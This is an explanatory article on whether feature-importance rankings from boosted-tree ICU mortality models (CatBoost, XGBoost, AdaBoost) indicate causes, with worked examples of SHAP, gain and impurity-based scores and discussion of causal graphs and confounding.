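# Do feature-importance rankings from boosted-tree models show what causes outcomes in intensive care?

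## Risk models, importance rankings and causes

An ICU risk model estimates the chance that an intensive care patient will have a given outcome, most often death in hospital, from data already in the patient's record. Many recent models use boosted trees, which add together the outputs of small decision trees, often hundreds of them. Studies that present such a model usually rank its predictors (inputs such as age or blood pressure, called features in machine learning) by how much the model relied on each. These models are fitted to predict outcomes, not to identify causes, though readers often take the highest-ranked predictors to be causes of death.

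### What the models predict, and from which data

Severity scores predicted the risk of death in intensive care before machine learning was used there. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes one of them, APACHE IV, the fourth version of the Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation. Staff collect physiological measurements, chronic illnesses, treatments and the admission diagnosis during a patient's first 24 hours. A logistic regression then combines these in a weighted sum and converts it into a probability of death. Hospitals can compare the actual number of deaths with the number predicted. This comparison requires accurate predictions, regardless of why they are accurate.

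In Hong Kong, APACHE IV predicted too many deaths between 2008 and 2018. Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, tried to improve on it using records of 140,904 admissions to 15 public hospitals. They dropped the 33,251 records with missing values, nearly a quarter, leaving 107,653 admissions and 18,648 deaths. Their models used 66 inputs covering demographics, chronic illnesses, the admission diagnosis, where the patient came from, whether the admission was planned, and the first day's worst vital signs and laboratory results. The most accurate model was built with CatBoost, a boosted-tree program with its own method of handling categorical predictors. Zhao and colleagues ranked its predictors by SHAP values, which use a rule from game theory to assign each predictor a share of each patient's prediction.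 Age, the Glasgow Coma Scale (a bedside score of consciousness) and urine output were the top three.

A feature-importance ranking applies only to the outcome the model was trained to predict. When the same team trained CatBoost to predict length of stay, the top three features became creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and two indicators of whether the patient's highest and lowest breathing rates came from a ventilator. *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction* (2026) covers death, length of stay, and septic shock within the next 24 hours in patients with sepsis, which is organ failure triggered by an infection. It lists the device delivering the patient's oxygen among the main predictors of death, but not among those of shock.

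Much of this research draws on two public databases. MIMIC-IV comes from a single hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It covers 94,458 intensive care stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022, and includes laboratory results, prescriptions, drug administration, fluid intake and output, procedures, billing diagnoses and bedside charts (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). The eICU database covers 200,859 stays in 335 units at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

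The MIMIC-IV and eICU data are by-products of care. Johnson and colleagues deliberately left the MIMIC-IV data uncleaned, and warn that they reflect the idiosyncrasies of routine practice. Pollard and colleagues report that only 152 of the 208 eICU hospitals have any records of drug infusions, and that the medication table lists orders, which staff usually but not always carried out. An empty field may therefore mean that an event did not happen or that nobody recorded it.

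### Decision trees and boosting

A decision tree sorts patients by yes-or-no questions. In an invented example, 150 of 1,000 patients die. The program tries each predictor at many cut-off points and keeps the question that best separates patients who die from those who survive. Here, that question is whether the Glasgow Coma Scale score is below 9. Of the 200 patients below 9, 80 die; of the other 800, 70 die. The program searches again among the 800 and selects age 75 or over. Of the 200 patients in that age group, 40 die; of the 600 younger patients, 30 die. The tree now has three end points, and each new patient gets the death rate of the one they reach, which is 40%, 20% or 5%.

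That search does not distinguish a predictor that causes death from one that is only associated with it. If a blood marker had split the 1,000 patients slightly better than the coma score, the program would have chosen the marker, and the coma score might never have appeared in the tree.

One small tree predicts poorly. Boosting combines many, fitting each to what the earlier ones got wrong. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire formulated in 1995, does this by changing the weight of each patient. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, set out the procedure, with the outcome y coded as +1 (say, death) or −1 (survival):

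1. Give each of the N patients the weight 1/N.
2. Fit a simple classifier f to the weighted data. Often it is a "stump", a tree with a single question.
3. Add up the weights of the patients it misclassified. Call this error e, and give the classifier the voting strength c = log((1 − e)/e).
4. Multiply the weights of the misclassified patients by (1 − e)/e, rescale all weights so that they sum to 1, and return to step 2.
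5. After the last round, add up the classifiers' votes, each multiplied by its c, and predict death if the total is positive.

If a classifier has an error of 20%, the weights of the patients it misclassified go up fourfold. After rescaling, those patients hold exactly half of the total weight. The same classifier would now do no better than chance, so the next one has to differ from it.

Gradient boosting followed a few years later. Leo Breiman had shown that AdaBoost amounts to steepest descent in a space of functions (Bühlmann and Hothorn 2008, *Boosting Algorithms*). Friedman (2001) built a general method for trees on related ideas in *Greedy function approximation*. The analyst chooses a loss, a measure of how badly predictions fit, and each new tree approximates the change in the predictions that would reduce the loss fastest. With the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes, this change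 is the observed outcome (1 or 0) minus the current predicted probability. A patient who died after a predicted risk of death of 10% contributes 0.9, and a survivor with the same prediction contributes −0.1. The program fits a tree to these differences, adds a fraction of it to the model, and repeats. CatBoost is a program of this kind.

AdaBoost turns out to fit the same description. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani derived it as a stagewise fit: each round adds one term to a running sum F(x), where x stands for the patient's recorded data, so as to reduce the average of exp(−yF(x)), the exponential loss. The sum that makes this loss smallest is

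F(x) = ½ log [ P(y = 1 | x) / P(y = −1 | x) ],

which is half the log-odds of the outcome. The two methods therefore belong to one family, and for the question of causes their common target matters more than their differences. Both aim at the probability of the outcome among patients whose records look like x. Neither loss contains a term for what would happen if somebody changed x.

The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. In the Hong Kong data, CatBoost reached 0.907 for predicting death and APACHE IV reached 0.875. XGBoost, another gradient-boosting program, came within 0.0004 of CatBoost, much less than the variation between test rounds. AdaBoost sometimes does worse. In *Improving mortality prediction in critically ill cancer patients*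 (2026), its AUROC for survival at 30 days was 0.675, against 0.741 for CatBoost. None of these figures is evidence about causes, because a predictor that is only a sign of approaching death can order patients as well as one that causes it.

### Causes and causal graphs

In the interventional sense, a variable causes an outcome if changing the variable would change the outcome's probability. In standard notation, P(death | do(X = x)) is the probability of death if somebody sets X to x, and P(death | X = x) is the death rate among patients whose X is already x. Boosted trees estimate the second kind of probability.

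Urine output illustrates the difference between predicting death and causing it. In Zhao and colleagues' data, patients who died had passed a median of 808 ml of urine on the first day, compared with 1,440 ml for survivors. A diuretic would increase urine output, but those medians cannot show whether it would also prevent deaths. Age cannot be changed at all, so its place at the top of a ranking does not correspond to any treatment.

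Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, connect this to an older distinction in statistics between predicting and explaining. A prediction model is successful if its estimates are accurate for future patients. Training reduces the gap between predicted and recorded outcomes, and it can do this without any causal knowledge. They use "explanation" to mean answering "What if?" questions about an intervention, such as what would happen if a given patient stopped smoking. In medicine, randomised trials are generally considered the best evidence for such answers. When a trial is impossible or unethical, researchers use non-randomised data and add assumptions.

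They often draw those assumptions as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. A small graph for intensive care might centre on severe infection, which lowers blood pressure. Low blood pressure reduces blood flow to the organs and can kill, so one arrow runs from infection to low blood pressure and another from low blood pressure to death. Low blood pressure is a mediator, a variable through which a cause affects the outcome.

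Leukaemia has an arrow to infection, because it weakens the immune system, and another to death, because it also kills in other ways, such as through bleeding. It is therefore a confounder, a common cause that would make infection and death correlated even if infection were harmless. C-reactive protein, which the liver releases during inflammation, is a consequence of infection, so it has an arrow from infection and none going out. Its level will be higher in patients who die, but if the graph is right, a drug that only removed the protein would save nobody. These roles depend on which pair of variables is being considered. For C-reactive protein and death, infection is a confounder.

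The last variable in the graph is admission to intensive care, with arrows from infection and major surgery. A variable that two others affect is a collider, and analysing only patients with one value of it distorts the results. Any analysis of an intensive care database has this restriction, because the database contains only people who were admitted. Many surgical patients are admitted for routine observation after an operation, whereas patients who have had no surgery must be there for some other reason, often a serious one. Among admitted patients, surgery will therefore be associated with less infection and fewer deaths, even if it protects no one from infection. The Hong Kong counts are consistent with this. About 10% of patients who came from the operating theatre or recovery room died, compared with 26% of those who came from a general ward, although the surgical patients may also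 have been healthier to begin with.

All these arrows are assumptions. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) acknowledges that observational data alone cannot verify a causal model. A doctor who believed that C-reactive protein itself does damage would add an arrow from it to death. Unless someone had measured the severity of the infection exactly, the same records could fit both diagrams.

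### Three questions inside "important"

A reader who learns that a predictor is important may have any of three questions in mind. The first is whether the model uses the predictor, so that altering the input alters the output. The second is whether the predictor carries information about the outcome, either alone or beyond what the other predictors provide. The third is whether changing the predictor in patients would change their outcomes.

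Published papers can easily blur the difference between how a model makes predictions and what causes outcomes. In *E-CatBoost*, Safaei, Safaei and colleagues (2022) trained CatBoost models on eICU data to predict death, and write that they analysed "how changing each underlying factor increases/decreases the mortality probability". They changed the model's inputs and observed how its estimate changed, but the wording could be read as a claim about what changes a patient's actual risk of death.

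The first question is also causal, but it concerns the software. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) defines explanation as finding which variables make a causal difference to the algorithm's output. The paper warns that a purely associational score can mislead even there, because the algorithm may be tracking an omitted variable that is strongly correlated with the high-scoring input. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) similarly caution that, for patients, a variable with a high SHAP value may be a stand-in for something unmeasured.

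Nobody has the full answer to the third question for real patients, so Carriero and colleagues simulated a population in which they set the causes of the outcome, kidney disease. Smoking raised the risk by causing hypertension. Diabetes raised it directly and also led doctors to prescribe insulin, which had no effect on the kidneys. Age also raised the risk, and both age and kidney disease made a hospital stay more likely. The team trained XGBoost on 20,000 simulated hospital patients, using smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescription as predictors but leaving out diabetes. The model reached an AUROC of 0.80 on 100,000 further patients, and its predicted risks matched the observed risks well.

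Of the four predictors, insulin prescription had the strongest association with the outcome, because it was a proxy for the missing diabetes diagnosis. It gave the model useful information, but stopping insulin would not have prevented any cases and would probably have harmed the patients. The model gave older patients lower predictions because the data included only people in hospital. This was accurate for those patients but the opposite of the effect of age built into the simulation. The simulation shows that a model can predict well while its ranking misplaces the causes, but it cannot show how often real rankings go wrong in these ways, because it used only four predictors and a graph chosen to make the point.

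Smoking ranked last, and the answers to the three questions differ most clearly for smoking. The model hardly used it. Smoking alone carried information about kidney disease, but it added almost none once the model included hypertension, because in this simulation smoking affected kidney disease only through hypertension. Preventing smoking would still have reduced the disease.

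## Four views of what a ranking shows, and the case for each

Researchers disagree about whether a ranking can help show what would happen to patients if a predictor changed. Some read the top predictors as factors that drive the outcome. Others hold that a ranking describes only the model. Some methodologists think a ranking can have causal meaning if someone first supplies causal knowledge, and some critics would drop explanations and judge models by how well they perform. Papers often mix these positions.

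### Rankings as lists of risk factors

Safaei and colleagues wrote that their CatBoost models had identified "the most critical risk factors" for death in the eICU data. They sorted patients into twelve disease groups, trained a model for each and ranked its predictors by SHAP values. Age was among the top three in nine groups and heart rate in seven. They checked the predictors that came up most often against published clinical findings and judged the results "in line with the clinical knowledge in the area".

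Shafiabady, Akume and colleagues, an Australian-led team, took a similar approach in *Explainable AI for mortality prediction*, published in *BMJ Health and Care Informatics* in February 2026. They set out to find the "variables influencing ICU mortality" and tested eight algorithms on 600 patient records from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. Gradient boosting classified 98.23% of patients correctly, and extra trees, which averages many partly random trees instead of boosting them, classified 98.33% correctly. The leading predictors were hypertension, tumours, and endocrine and digestive disease. According to Charles Darwin University's *AI models show promising results in ICU mortality predictions*, these predictors came from the extra-trees model, and the team also examined how well the algorithms agreed with medical knowledge. Shafiabady expects such systems to help clinicians find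 patients who need "urgent attention or targeted interventions".

The best argument for this reading is that strong predictors are often real causes. A condition that kills many patients will usually be more common among those who die, so a search that starts with strong predictors should find causes faster than one that starts at random. In an invented example, 10 of a model's 50 predictors are causes, and 6 of those causes are in the top ten. Causes then make up 60% of the top ten, compared with 20% of the whole list. If only 2 of the causes were in the top ten, the ranking would do no better than a random draw, so the argument depends on how easily other variables reach the top. Computing the ranking also takes little work because the records already exist, whereas a trial is slow and can test only a few treatments.

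Agreement with medical knowledge adds less support than it seems to, because much of that knowledge also consists of associations. To support the ranking of heart rate, Safaei and colleagues cite earlier findings that a fast pulse on the first day is associated with death, but the same confounders could have produced both the ranking and those findings. They also do not discuss some high-ranking predictors, such as the time between hospital admission and intensive care admission, which was among the top three for poisoned patients.

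Such checks can also miss mistakes. In the CatBoost model, a red blood cell count of 1.97 million per microlitre lowered one cancer patient's predicted risk of death. Safaei and colleagues list this count among the patient's normal values, but it is about half the usual lower limit and indicates severe anaemia.

A predictor can also make medical sense without being something clinicians can treat. In *Development and validation of an explainable machine learning model for mortality prediction* (2026), a study of intensive care patients with lung cancer, the strongest predictor was the SOFA score, a sum of points for failing organs, and two other severity scores ranked high. The researchers call this pattern consistent with critical care knowledge, and it is, because clinicians designed these scores to track how ill a patient is. But the ranking does not show which organ failure to treat, or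 how.

Rankings by the absolute size of SHAP values also omit the direction of each association. Hypertension ranked first on the Australian list, but in *A retrospective study of mortality for perioperative cardiac arrests* (2022) it appeared to protect patients. The studies cover different patients, so both results could be right as predictions, but neither shows what lowering a patient's blood pressure would do.

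### Rankings as descriptions of a model

The cardiac arrest researchers added that they wrote of "association" because the effects they reported described the model's behaviour and were not necessarily causal. Many clinical papers now include such a disclaimer, often in the methods section. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* (2026), which uses MIMIC-IV, states that SHAP values "should not be interpreted causally". *Interpretable machine learning identifies a clinically inferred inflammasome-associated inflammatory injury phenotype* (2026), on pneumonia in children, similarly warns against concluding that a high-ranking variable "causally drives severe disease". *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline* (2026), on calcium deposits in the coronary arteries, adds that correlated predictors may share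 information, which affects the credit each one receives.

CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, explains the disclaimer. Suppose a model flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, and an explanation tool lists low blood pressure as the main contributor. A doctor will naturally infer that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure. That may be true, but the tool has only identified an input the model used, and models can use any correlation in their training data.

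On this view, describing the model is useful even if the description doesn't show what causes outcomes, because it can expose a model that is right for the wrong reasons. CHAI gives the example of a model that correctly classified a brain scan as showing a tumour, but which an explanation tool showed had relied on the patient's eyeball. Developers of brain-imaging models now often remove eyes and skulls from scans before training.

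Even claims about the model need care. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, lists three misreadings found in published papers: that a feature "caused" the prediction, that a feature with a higher score matters more for the underlying phenomenon, and that the score is a slope, so that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of the score. A simple case shows why the third is wrong. If a model adds 0.02 to its risk score for each year of age and the average patient is 65, an 80-year-old receives a SHAP value of 15 × 0.02 = 0.3 for age, but one more year would add only 0.02.

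Papers do not always keep to the disclaimer, which weakens it. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome* (2026), on brain haemorrhage, states that SHAP "does not infer causality", but does so under the heading "SHAP and causal inference analysis". The researchers call their interpretations "hypothesis-generating". That wording fits the best argument for reading rankings as lists of risk factors, provided somebody then tests the hypotheses.

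### Rankings with causal knowledge added

A disclaimer does not help a reader who wants to know which predictors are causes. Martin and Haufe (2026) argue in *cc-Shapley* that calculations based on data alone generally cannot identify causes, and that adding causal knowledge can at least remove some errors.

Their main example is a blood glucose test for diabetes, taken by a patient who has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. They assume that

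glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates eaten + 40 (if the patient has diabetes) + random variation.

In this invented population, 15% of people have diabetes, and breakfast has no effect on who has it. Yet standard Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, make a large breakfast look protective, because the same glucose reading is weaker evidence of diabetes after a large breakfast. A healthy person who ate 100 units of carbohydrate would have a reading of about 125, so someone with that reading after that breakfast probably does not have diabetes. Someone who ate nothing would have a reading of about 85 if healthy and about 125 if diabetic, so a reading of 125 makes diabetes nearly certain.

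Breakfast improves the prediction of diabetes because it accounts for part of the glucose reading. Glucose is a collider, because breakfast and diabetes both affect it. Something similar could happen in intensive care with urine output, which diuretics raise and kidney failure lowers. If two patients pass the same amount of urine, the one on a diuretic probably has worse kidneys. A model could then associate the diuretic with death even if the drug did no harm.

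Readers know enough about diabetes to reject the idea that breakfast prevents it. Martin and Haufe put that knowledge into a causal graph and change the Shapley formula so that it treats the other predictors as if somebody had set their values. The importance of breakfast then falls to zero, mainly because the graph has no path by which breakfast could affect diabetes. Glucose keeps its importance, although in the graph it is a consequence of diabetes. The corrected ranking contains fewer misleading associations, but it is still not a list of causes.

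Supporters of this approach differ over where the causal knowledge should come from. The guide *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes methods whose scores have a causal interpretation if the model approximates the true average outcome well and the user has drawn the correct causal graph. It calls these conditions strong. *Causal SHAP* (2025) instead uses causal discovery, in which an algorithm infers the graph from the data. Experts then don't have to draw the graph, but the method requires further assumptions.

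Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) state in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* that SHAP values are not evidence of causal effects and that causal questions need separate methods. But they also want developers to check whether the most influential predictors fit established biological or clinical knowledge, ideally with a causal graph. By their standard, a model fails if its explanations rest mainly on predictors without a plausible mechanism.

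Plausibility is a loose standard, as their own intensive care example suggests. In a model that predicts infection with the bacterium *E. coli*, the leading predictors include sepsis and the use of sedatives. A link between sepsis and infection is plausible, but sepsis may be a result of the infection. A reviewer who drew a graph would at least have to choose the direction of the arrow between the two.

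### Doing without explanations

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that explaining a black box, a model too complex for people to follow, may not help with medical decisions. Readers find it hard not to interpret an explanation causally. As a result, clinicians may trust a model too much when its explanation matches what they already believe, or reject a good model when the explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge. A doctor could easily reject the simulated kidney disease model of Carriero and colleagues, for example, because its lower predictions for older patients, though accurate, might look like a mistake.

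The paper would base trust on validation and impact studies instead. Validation checks a model's predictions against what happened to patients, preferably patients from other hospitals or later years. An impact study examines whether doctors and patients make better decisions when they use the model. CHAI lists a related argument, that evidence-based medicine is empirical and does not always require an understanding of mechanisms. By this standard, the studies that interpret rankings as risk factors still need much more testing. Safaei and colleagues tested their models within the eICU data and recommended validation on other databases. Shafiabady and colleagues note that their work still requires clinical validation.

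*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) argues the opposite. It mainly answers critics who object that an explanation produced after training only approximates how the model reaches its output. One critic, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argues that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the original model, making the original unnecessary. Others fear that explanations reassure users without improving their understanding, and cite a study in which even untrained models produced intuitively convincing explanations.

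Hatherley and two fellow philosophers reply that an approximation can still be useful. Human experts also give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and doctors rely on them anyway. Explanations can help users predict how a model's output will change when its inputs change. In one experiment, they helped radiologists overrule wrong predictions more often. A clinician can use them, together with information about how developers built the model and tested it for bias, to justify a decision. The philosophers accept that explanations sometimes increase overreliance on a model, and suggest remedies such as requiring users to make their own judgement first.

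This answers the complaint about approximation well, but it leaves the causal problem largely unsolved. A perfectly faithful explanation of the simulated kidney model would still assign importance to the harmless insulin prescriptions. On the other side, validation and impact studies can show that a model is accurate and that using it helps patients, but they don't show which predictors are causes, so a researcher looking for new treatments would need other evidence. The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest, since Hatherley and colleagues want detailed monitoring of how medical AI performs once it is in use.

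### Where the views part

The views differ partly over what the scores measure. Anyone who reads a ranking as a list of risk factors assumes that a predictor's score reflects its role in the disease. If the score instead depends on the formula used to calculate it, or on which correlated predictors are in the model, the order of the list has no fixed medical meaning.

Researchers also disagree about how much agreement between methods proves. Shafiabady and colleagues report that SHAP, Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple model around one patient's prediction, consistently identified the same leading predictors. Some of that agreement is unsurprising because SHAP is itself a way of estimating Shapley values. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating the SHAP analysis on 1,000 random redraws of the patients and rejecting models whose top predictors keep changing order. This guards against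 chance effects of sampling but not against confounding, which would be present in every redraw.

The views also differ in how much they consider where the data come from. In the CatBoost model from *Improving mortality prediction in critically ill cancer patients*, ventilatory support was the strongest predictor of death in intensive care, followed by the goals of treatment. Doctors choose both based on how ill the patient is. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026), which studied patients with an irregular heartbeat, found that early use of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, was associated with higher predicted mortality. The researchers interpreted its use as a sign of unstable circulation rather than a cause of death. This interpretation is sensible, but they drew it from their medical knowledge and not from the SHAP values.

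Causal evidence offers a more direct test. If rankings find causes, treatments that change high-ranking predictors should often change outcomes in trials. Where no trial exists, *From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics* (2026) recommends causal graphs and target-trial emulation, which analyses existing records as though they came from a trial. These tests could also show whether rankings are a good source of hypotheses. If they are, a list of hypotheses drawn from rankings should produce more successes than a list drawn up without them.

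Finally, the views depend on different expectations of the people who supply causal assumptions or review the results. Zhang and colleagues rely on these people to recognise an implausible predictor. Hatherley and colleagues believe clinicians can benefit from imperfect explanations if the system is designed to make them think. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* assumes that many will read causes into an explanation regardless of the accompanying text.

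## How tree ensembles compute their own importance scores

Programs compute built-in importance from a fitted model's trees. While building the trees, a program records how many patients reached each split and how outcomes or predictions differed between the two branches. A predictor's importance score adds up some of these numbers across the splits that use it. The main programs use different formulas, and some offer several.

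An invented split can illustrate most of these scores. A tree splits 100 patients, 20 of whom die, by whether their lactate is above 4 mmol/l. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Of the 30 patients above 4 mmol/l, 14 die. Of the other 70, 6 die.

### Impurity decrease

Gini impurity measures how mixed a group is. If a share p of the group dies, the impurity is 2p(1 − p). It is zero when everyone dies or everyone survives, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half die. For the 100 patients:

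- everyone: 2 × 0.200 × 0.800 = 0.320
- lactate above 4: 2 × 0.467 × 0.533 = 0.498
- lactate of 4 or below: 2 × 0.086 × 0.914 = 0.157

The impurity after the split, weighted by the size of the two groups, is 0.30 × 0.498 + 0.70 × 0.157 = 0.259. The split lowered the impurity by 0.061, and the program adds that amount to lactate's score.

Splits further down the tree count for less, because fewer patients reach them. Suppose the tree next divides the 70 low-lactate patients by age. Five of the 20 patients aged 75 or over die, as does 1 of the 50 younger ones. Impurity within this group falls from 0.157 to 0.135. The group contains 70% of the patients, so the score for age is 0.7 × 0.022 = 0.015. The program then rescales the scores to sum to 1, which gives lactate 0.80 and age 0.20.

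scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library for Python, defines importance in this way. scikit-learn's *AdaBoostClassifier*, a page of its documentation, describes the score as the normalised total reduction of the splitting criterion, also known as Gini importance. Random forests, which average many trees grown on random redraws of the patients, commonly use it too.

Weighting by group size gives a rare condition a low score, however deadly it is. Suppose 2 of the 100 patients have acute liver failure and both die, while 18 of the other 98 die. A split on liver failure lowers impurity by only 0.026, less than half the reduction from the lactate split, even though liver failure may be the most important fact about those two patients.

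### Gain, split count and cover

XGBoost scores a split by its gain, the amount by which the split improves the fit. On each side of the split, the program adds up the boosting differences (outcome minus predicted probability p) to get G₁ and G₂, and p(1 − p) to get H₁ and H₂. A penalty λ, set to 1 by default, discourages large adjustments based on few patients. Then

gain = G₁²/(H₁ + λ) + G₂²/(H₂ + λ) − (G₁ + G₂)²/(H₁ + H₂ + λ).

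Some accounts halve this figure, which does not change any ranking.

Suppose the model starts by giving all 100 patients a 20% risk of death. It predicts 6 deaths among the 30 patients with high lactate, but 14 occurred, so G₁ = 8 and H₁ = 30 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 4.8. It predicts 14 deaths among the other 70, but 6 occurred, so G₂ = −8 and H₂ = 11.2. The gain is 64/5.8 + 64/12.2 − 0 = 16.3.

By default, XGBoost moves its predictions only 30% of the way towards the values calculated from this split. Much of the error remains, so the next tree may split on lactate at the same point. This second split has a gain of 8.0, which raises lactate's total gain to 24.3 but lowers its average gain per split from 16.3 to 12.1. A predictor can therefore fall in a ranking by average gain because the model used it more often.

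XGBoost's *Python API Reference* lists five importance scores for tree models. "Weight" is the number of splits that use the predictor, "gain" is the average gain of those splits, and "cover" is their average coverage. The other two are total gain and total coverage. A split's coverage is the sum of p(1 − p) over the patients who reach it, where p is a patient's predicted risk. In the example, coverage at the first split is 100 × 0.16 = 16. A patient with a predicted risk of 50% adds 0.25 to coverage and one with a risk of 1% adds about 0.01, so for the same number of patients, splits have higher coverage when outcomes are uncertain. Coverage does not depend on whether the split improved the predictions.

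These scores can put different predictors first in the same fitted model, as in this invented example:

| Predictor | Number of splits | Average gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Lactate | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| On a ventilator (yes/no) | 4 | 30 | 120 |

Age ranks first by number of splits, ventilation by average gain and lactate by total gain. The ranking a researcher sees may depend on which command they used. XGBoost's get_score function returns split counts by default. Its scikit-learn-style interface returns average gain, according to *Xgboost Feature Importance Computed in 3 Ways with Python*, a guide from the software company MLJAR.

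LightGBM, another gradient-boosting program, uses "gain" to mean the total over all splits, whereas XGBoost uses it to mean the average. Two papers that both report "gain" may therefore have measured different things. LightGBM's *[python] Configure choice of `feature_importance_` in sklearn API*, the code change that let users choose a score, made the number of splits the default and offered "gain" as the alternative.

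Researchers sometimes get these defaults wrong. In *Interpretation of machine learning predictions for patient outcomes in electronic health records* (2019), La Cava, Bauer and colleagues write that XGBoost uses Gini importance by default, but none of the five scores that XGBoost documents is based on Gini impurity. A published ranking is hard to interpret unless the paper names the program, its version and the type of score.

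### CatBoost's two scores

For models that predict outcomes such as death, CatBoost's default score is PredictionValuesChange. It measures how far apart the model's outputs are on the two sides of a split. CatBoost's *Feature importance* gives the formula

(v₁ − m)² × c₁ + (v₂ − m)² × c₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are the values that the tree adds to the prediction in two leaves (end points), c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of patients in them, and m is the average of the two values, weighted by those numbers.

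Suppose the tree adds 0.8 to the log-odds of death for the 30 patients with high lactate and subtracts 0.3 for the other 70. The average is (30 × 0.8 − 70 × 0.3)/100 = 0.03. The split is worth

30 × 0.77² + 70 × 0.33² = 17.8 + 7.6 = 25.4.

In a tree with more questions, CatBoost compares leaves whose paths differ only in the answer about lactate. For instance, it compares older patients with high and low lactate, then younger patients with high and low lactate. It adds up the results over all trees and rescales the scores of all predictors to sum to 100. If lactate's total before rescaling were 25.4 and all other splits added up to 76.2, its importance would be 25.4/101.6, or 25 out of 100.

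CatBoost can also combine several predictors and split on the combination. It then divides the combination's importance score equally among those predictors. If a combination of admission type and previous ward scores 12, each receives 6, even if nearly all of the useful information came from the previous ward.

PredictionValuesChange measures only how much the predictions vary. Its formula does not include the recorded outcomes, although they influenced the leaf values during training. CatBoost's other main score, LossFunctionChange, does use the outcomes: it is the model's loss without the predictor minus its loss with the predictor, calculated on a dataset that the user supplies. CatBoost makes it the default only for models that order items, such as search results.

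The usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes is the average of −log(q), where q is the predicted probability of the actual outcome. In the same split, the leaf values 0.8 and −0.3 change a starting risk of 20% to predicted risks of 35.7% and 15.6%. With 14 deaths in the first group and 6 in the second, the loss is 0.435. To remove lactate, CatBoost replaces both leaf values with their weighted average, 0.03. Every patient then has a predicted risk of 20.5%, and the loss rises to 0.500. LossFunctionChange is this increase, about 0.066.

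If the same tree is applied to 100 patients at a second hospital, where 30 again have high lactate but 20% of each group die, PredictionValuesChange is still 25.4 because the leaf values and group sizes are the same. Lactate makes the predictions worse at this hospital, raising the loss from 0.500 to 0.523, so LossFunctionChange is −0.022.

LossFunctionChange comes closer to measuring whether a predictor is useful. According to CatBoost, it approximates how the model would compare with one trained without the predictor, since retraining for every predictor would take too long. A model retrained without lactate could compensate by using a related measurement, such as blood acidity. The approximation cannot make that substitution because it keeps the original trees and only averages their leaves, so it may overstate how much worse the model would perform if a hospital stopped measuring lactate.

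### Votes in AdaBoost

AdaBoost gives a classifier with weighted error e a vote of log((1 − e)/e). scikit-learn's *Weight Boosting*, the source code for the library's AdaBoost models, computes each feature's importance as the average of its scores across the trees, weighted by each tree's vote.

By default, each tree asks a single question. Suppose a model has three such trees, which split on lactate, age and urine output and have errors of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The votes are

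- lactate: log(0.80/0.20) = 1.386
- age: log(0.70/0.30) = 0.847
- urine output: log(0.60/0.40) = 0.405

These add up to 2.64, so the importance scores are 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15.

With one-question trees, the size of the impurity decrease does not affect these scores, although the documentation calls them impurity-based. scikit-learn rescales the scores within each tree to sum to 1, so the only predictor in a one-question tree scores 1 whether its split lowers impurity by 0.061 or by 0.001. This is the score before scikit-learn applies the trees' voting weights.

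A tree can also have an error of 0.20 while predicting the same outcome for every patient. The lactate split in the 100 patients would do this. Of the 30 patients with high lactate, 16 survive, so the tree predicts survival for them, as it does for the other 70. It is wrong only for the 20 patients who die. Changing a patient's lactate would not change the tree's prediction, but AdaBoost would still give the tree a vote of 1.386 and credit all of it to lactate. This problem is most likely when deaths are uncommon, as they are in most intensive care data.

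AdaBoost reweights the patients after each tree, so the errors of later trees, including the error of 0.30 for age, are measured on the reweighted patients rather than the original group. If another predictor had come first, the weights would have been different, and the error for age might have been too.

The number of trees in AdaBoost limits how many predictors can have a nonzero importance. The default in scikit-learn is 50 trees, and Zhao and colleagues used 66 inputs for the Hong Kong patients. With the default settings, at least 16 of those inputs would have an importance of exactly zero, including any that were good predictors but never the best choice in a round.

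Older AdaBoost rankings may weight every tree equally. scikit-learn's *sklearn.ensemble.AdaBoostClassifier*, for version 1.3, lists a variant called SAMME.R as the default. In this variant, each tree contributes estimated probabilities instead of a yes-or-no vote. In an earlier version of scikit-learn's *Weight Boosting*, the code gave every SAMME.R tree a weight of 1, which makes importance a plain average. If the three trees above had come from SAMME.R, lactate, age and urine output would each have scored one third. Current versions of scikit-learn no longer offer SAMME.R, so a researcher who reruns an old analysis may get a different ranking from the same patients.

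### No direction, and no new patients

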